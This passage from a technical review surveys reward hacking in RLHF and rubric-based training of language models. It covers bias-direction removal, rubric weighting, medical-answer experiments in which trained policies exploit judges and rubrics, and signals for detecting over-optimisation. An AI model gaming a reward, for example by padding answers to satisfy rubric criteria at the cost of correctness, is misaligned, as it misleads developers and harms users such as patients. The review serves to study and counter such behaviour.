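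Other methods estimate a single reward model's uncertainty and lower its scores where it is high. Miao and colleagues proved that their latent penalty is equivalent to such a method, because it lowers the reward for answers unlike the SFT model's. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy, and that some other estimators may do the same.

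### Removing one weight

If a developer knows about an unwanted weight, another option is to remove it from the finished reward model. For length, Fein and colleagues take concise and verbose versions of correct solutions and average the network's final internal representation over each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. For every new answer with representation h, they remove this direction before the last layer computes the score:

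h_new = h − (p · h) p

Two answers that differ only along p then get the same score.

The correction cut the correlation between length and score in the OpenAssistant model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and position bias in three. After the hedging correction, the reward models tended to score direct wording higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong, as a well-calibrated judge would.

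The method failed on sycophancy. Making a reward model agree less with users' wrong suggestions also made it agree less with right ones or had other drawbacks, apparently because the network represents agreement along the same direction as useful signals. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' writing styles as too complex for this correction. To reduce agreement with false beliefs, developers could instead use Shapira and colleagues' minimal penalty if they can detect such beliefs.

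Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama. A half-strength correction left the correlation for Skywork Llama roughly unchanged, so the strength has to be tuned for each model.

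The corrections also generally narrowed the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, so the same KL penalty would constrain the policy more. Fein and colleagues tested the length correction with best-of-64 sampling, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but they did not train a policy.

### Who sets the weights when people can read them

A reward built from named parts lets developers check directly for unwanted weights. ArmoRM, the public reward model used in Murthy and colleagues' PPO runs, predicts separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and a small network sets their weights for each prompt. But the network learns these weights from preference comparisons, so they can reflect the same unintended preferences as an ordinary reward model.

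Luo and colleagues (2025) split preferences into components without naming them first, by finding the main directions in which preferred and rejected answers differ. A developer can then fit the weights to one user's choices, although a component may not match any value a person would recognise. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional scores show where raters may disagree, but the developer must still decide how much weight to give the low end of the distribution.

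With a written rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, so whoever writes the rubric chooses the weights. The writer may be a language model, as in the public collection RubricHub, whose criteria are generated automatically. The model's judgement of what matters then replaces the trade-offs that raters make when choosing between answers.

The written weights may also differ greatly from the effective ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how many points the reward changed.

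| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording alone changed the reward by about 1 point, so the weighted sum barely reflects the loss of the key advice. Naming one more item can more than offset that loss. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

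### Over-optimisation of rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3 4B on the weighted sum. The model's score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria that training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

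Shortening the answers or changing the criteria's weights didn't reverse the fall in appropriateness, and a stronger KL penalty did so only once the policy had stopped learning. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 without lowering the score on the detailed criteria, but this was still far below the untrained model's score. SFT on the same rubric data, without reinforcement learning, ended above the untrained model. A language model, not clinicians, scored the answers in all these tests.

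A rubric reward can go wrong in two ways, since the judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems by training Qwen2.5 7B with a weak or a strong judge and checking the results with three frontier models. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

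Training with a stronger judge did not solve the problems with the rubric. The three frontier models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The researchers' likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6% depended on checking whether the answer was true or on leaving something out. The physician-written rubrics for the HealthBench benchmark also give most of their weight, 76.1%, to inclusion. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to list every way it could go wrong.

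The damage depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue. They disagreed with each other in science.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. On average, this leaves the criteria's relative weights unchanged. Without dropout, a stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores climbed to 72%.

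Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the average score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% without dropout. But the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it near its peak would have helped more.

Other recent work changes the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs their defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge can still mark a criterion as met after the researchers delete the passage that met it. Its method adapts the rubric to the policy's answers during training.

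### Warning signs during a run

The proxy reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so developers need another signal to stop a run near that peak. The most direct is a second judge's score. Yang, Guo and colleagues had a stronger model grade responses to a fixed set of prompts every 20 steps, at 20 times the training judge's price per token. A second judge that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so some checks should use a judge with no rubric.

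Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be without it:

gap = average per token of log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the three frontier models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

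Any two measures that rise through most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlation. Even the timing is fairly rough evidence, since the peak may come after quality has started to fall. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Researchers can therefore use the gap to detect a weak judge, but not a bad rubric.

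Growing disagreement among reward models could also signal that the policy is producing answers the comparisons didn't cover. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data agreed less and less as RLHF went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. But disagreement probably wouldn't have revealed the increasing use of lists, because all the reward models favoured them.

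Miao and colleagues track what share of the policy's answers are statistical outliers in InfoRM's latent space, compared with the SFT model's answers. When the policy was trained with an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early on and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in InfoRM's space, but outliers in an ordinary reward model's space weren't a reliable sign of hacking. However, an answer could also be an outlier because it is better than anything the SFT model writes.

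Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of parameter change at steps 20 and 80. The similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 out of 1 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run where the policy exploited the shortcut. By step 80, however, the policy had already learned the shortcut, so developers would have to make the comparison much earlier.

Before training, developers can also use the reference policy's answers alone to predict how the gold reward will change, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues show. A developer scores about a thousand answers per prompt with both the proxy and a more trusted judge, then reweights them to match the exact solution. The forecast is less reliable at high η, where a few high-scoring answers dominate the average.

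### Whether the balance of values survives

Most of these methods reduce the proxy's errors or slow the policy's exploitation of them, and researchers usually judge the result by a single overall score. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments, and Deng and colleagues used success on mathematics problems. A policy could score well on any of these measures and still express a different balance of values from the one its developers intended. Mahmoud and colleagues found the trade of correctness for completeness only because they rated the two separately.

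Some of these methods could also shift the balance between values. A KL or latent penalty favours the values the SFT model already expresses, whether or not raters share them. Cautious ensembles lower the reward for answers on which their members disagree, and the members may disagree most about values that are rare in the comparisons, such as justice and rights in hh-rlhf. Every member can easily learn a preference for lists, so a cautious ensemble could favour formatting over a value that matters more, but neither ensemble study tested for this.

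A direct test would use pairs of answers in which two values conflict, such as a candid answer and a kind but misleading one. Researchers could ask people how often they would choose each, then check whether training moves the policy's choices towards or away from people's choices. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' forecast would also work with an attribute, such as length, in place of the gold reward. It would then be the same calculation as Shapira and colleagues' covariance test. A developer could use it to predict changes in length, hedging and agreement from one set of answers before training begins.
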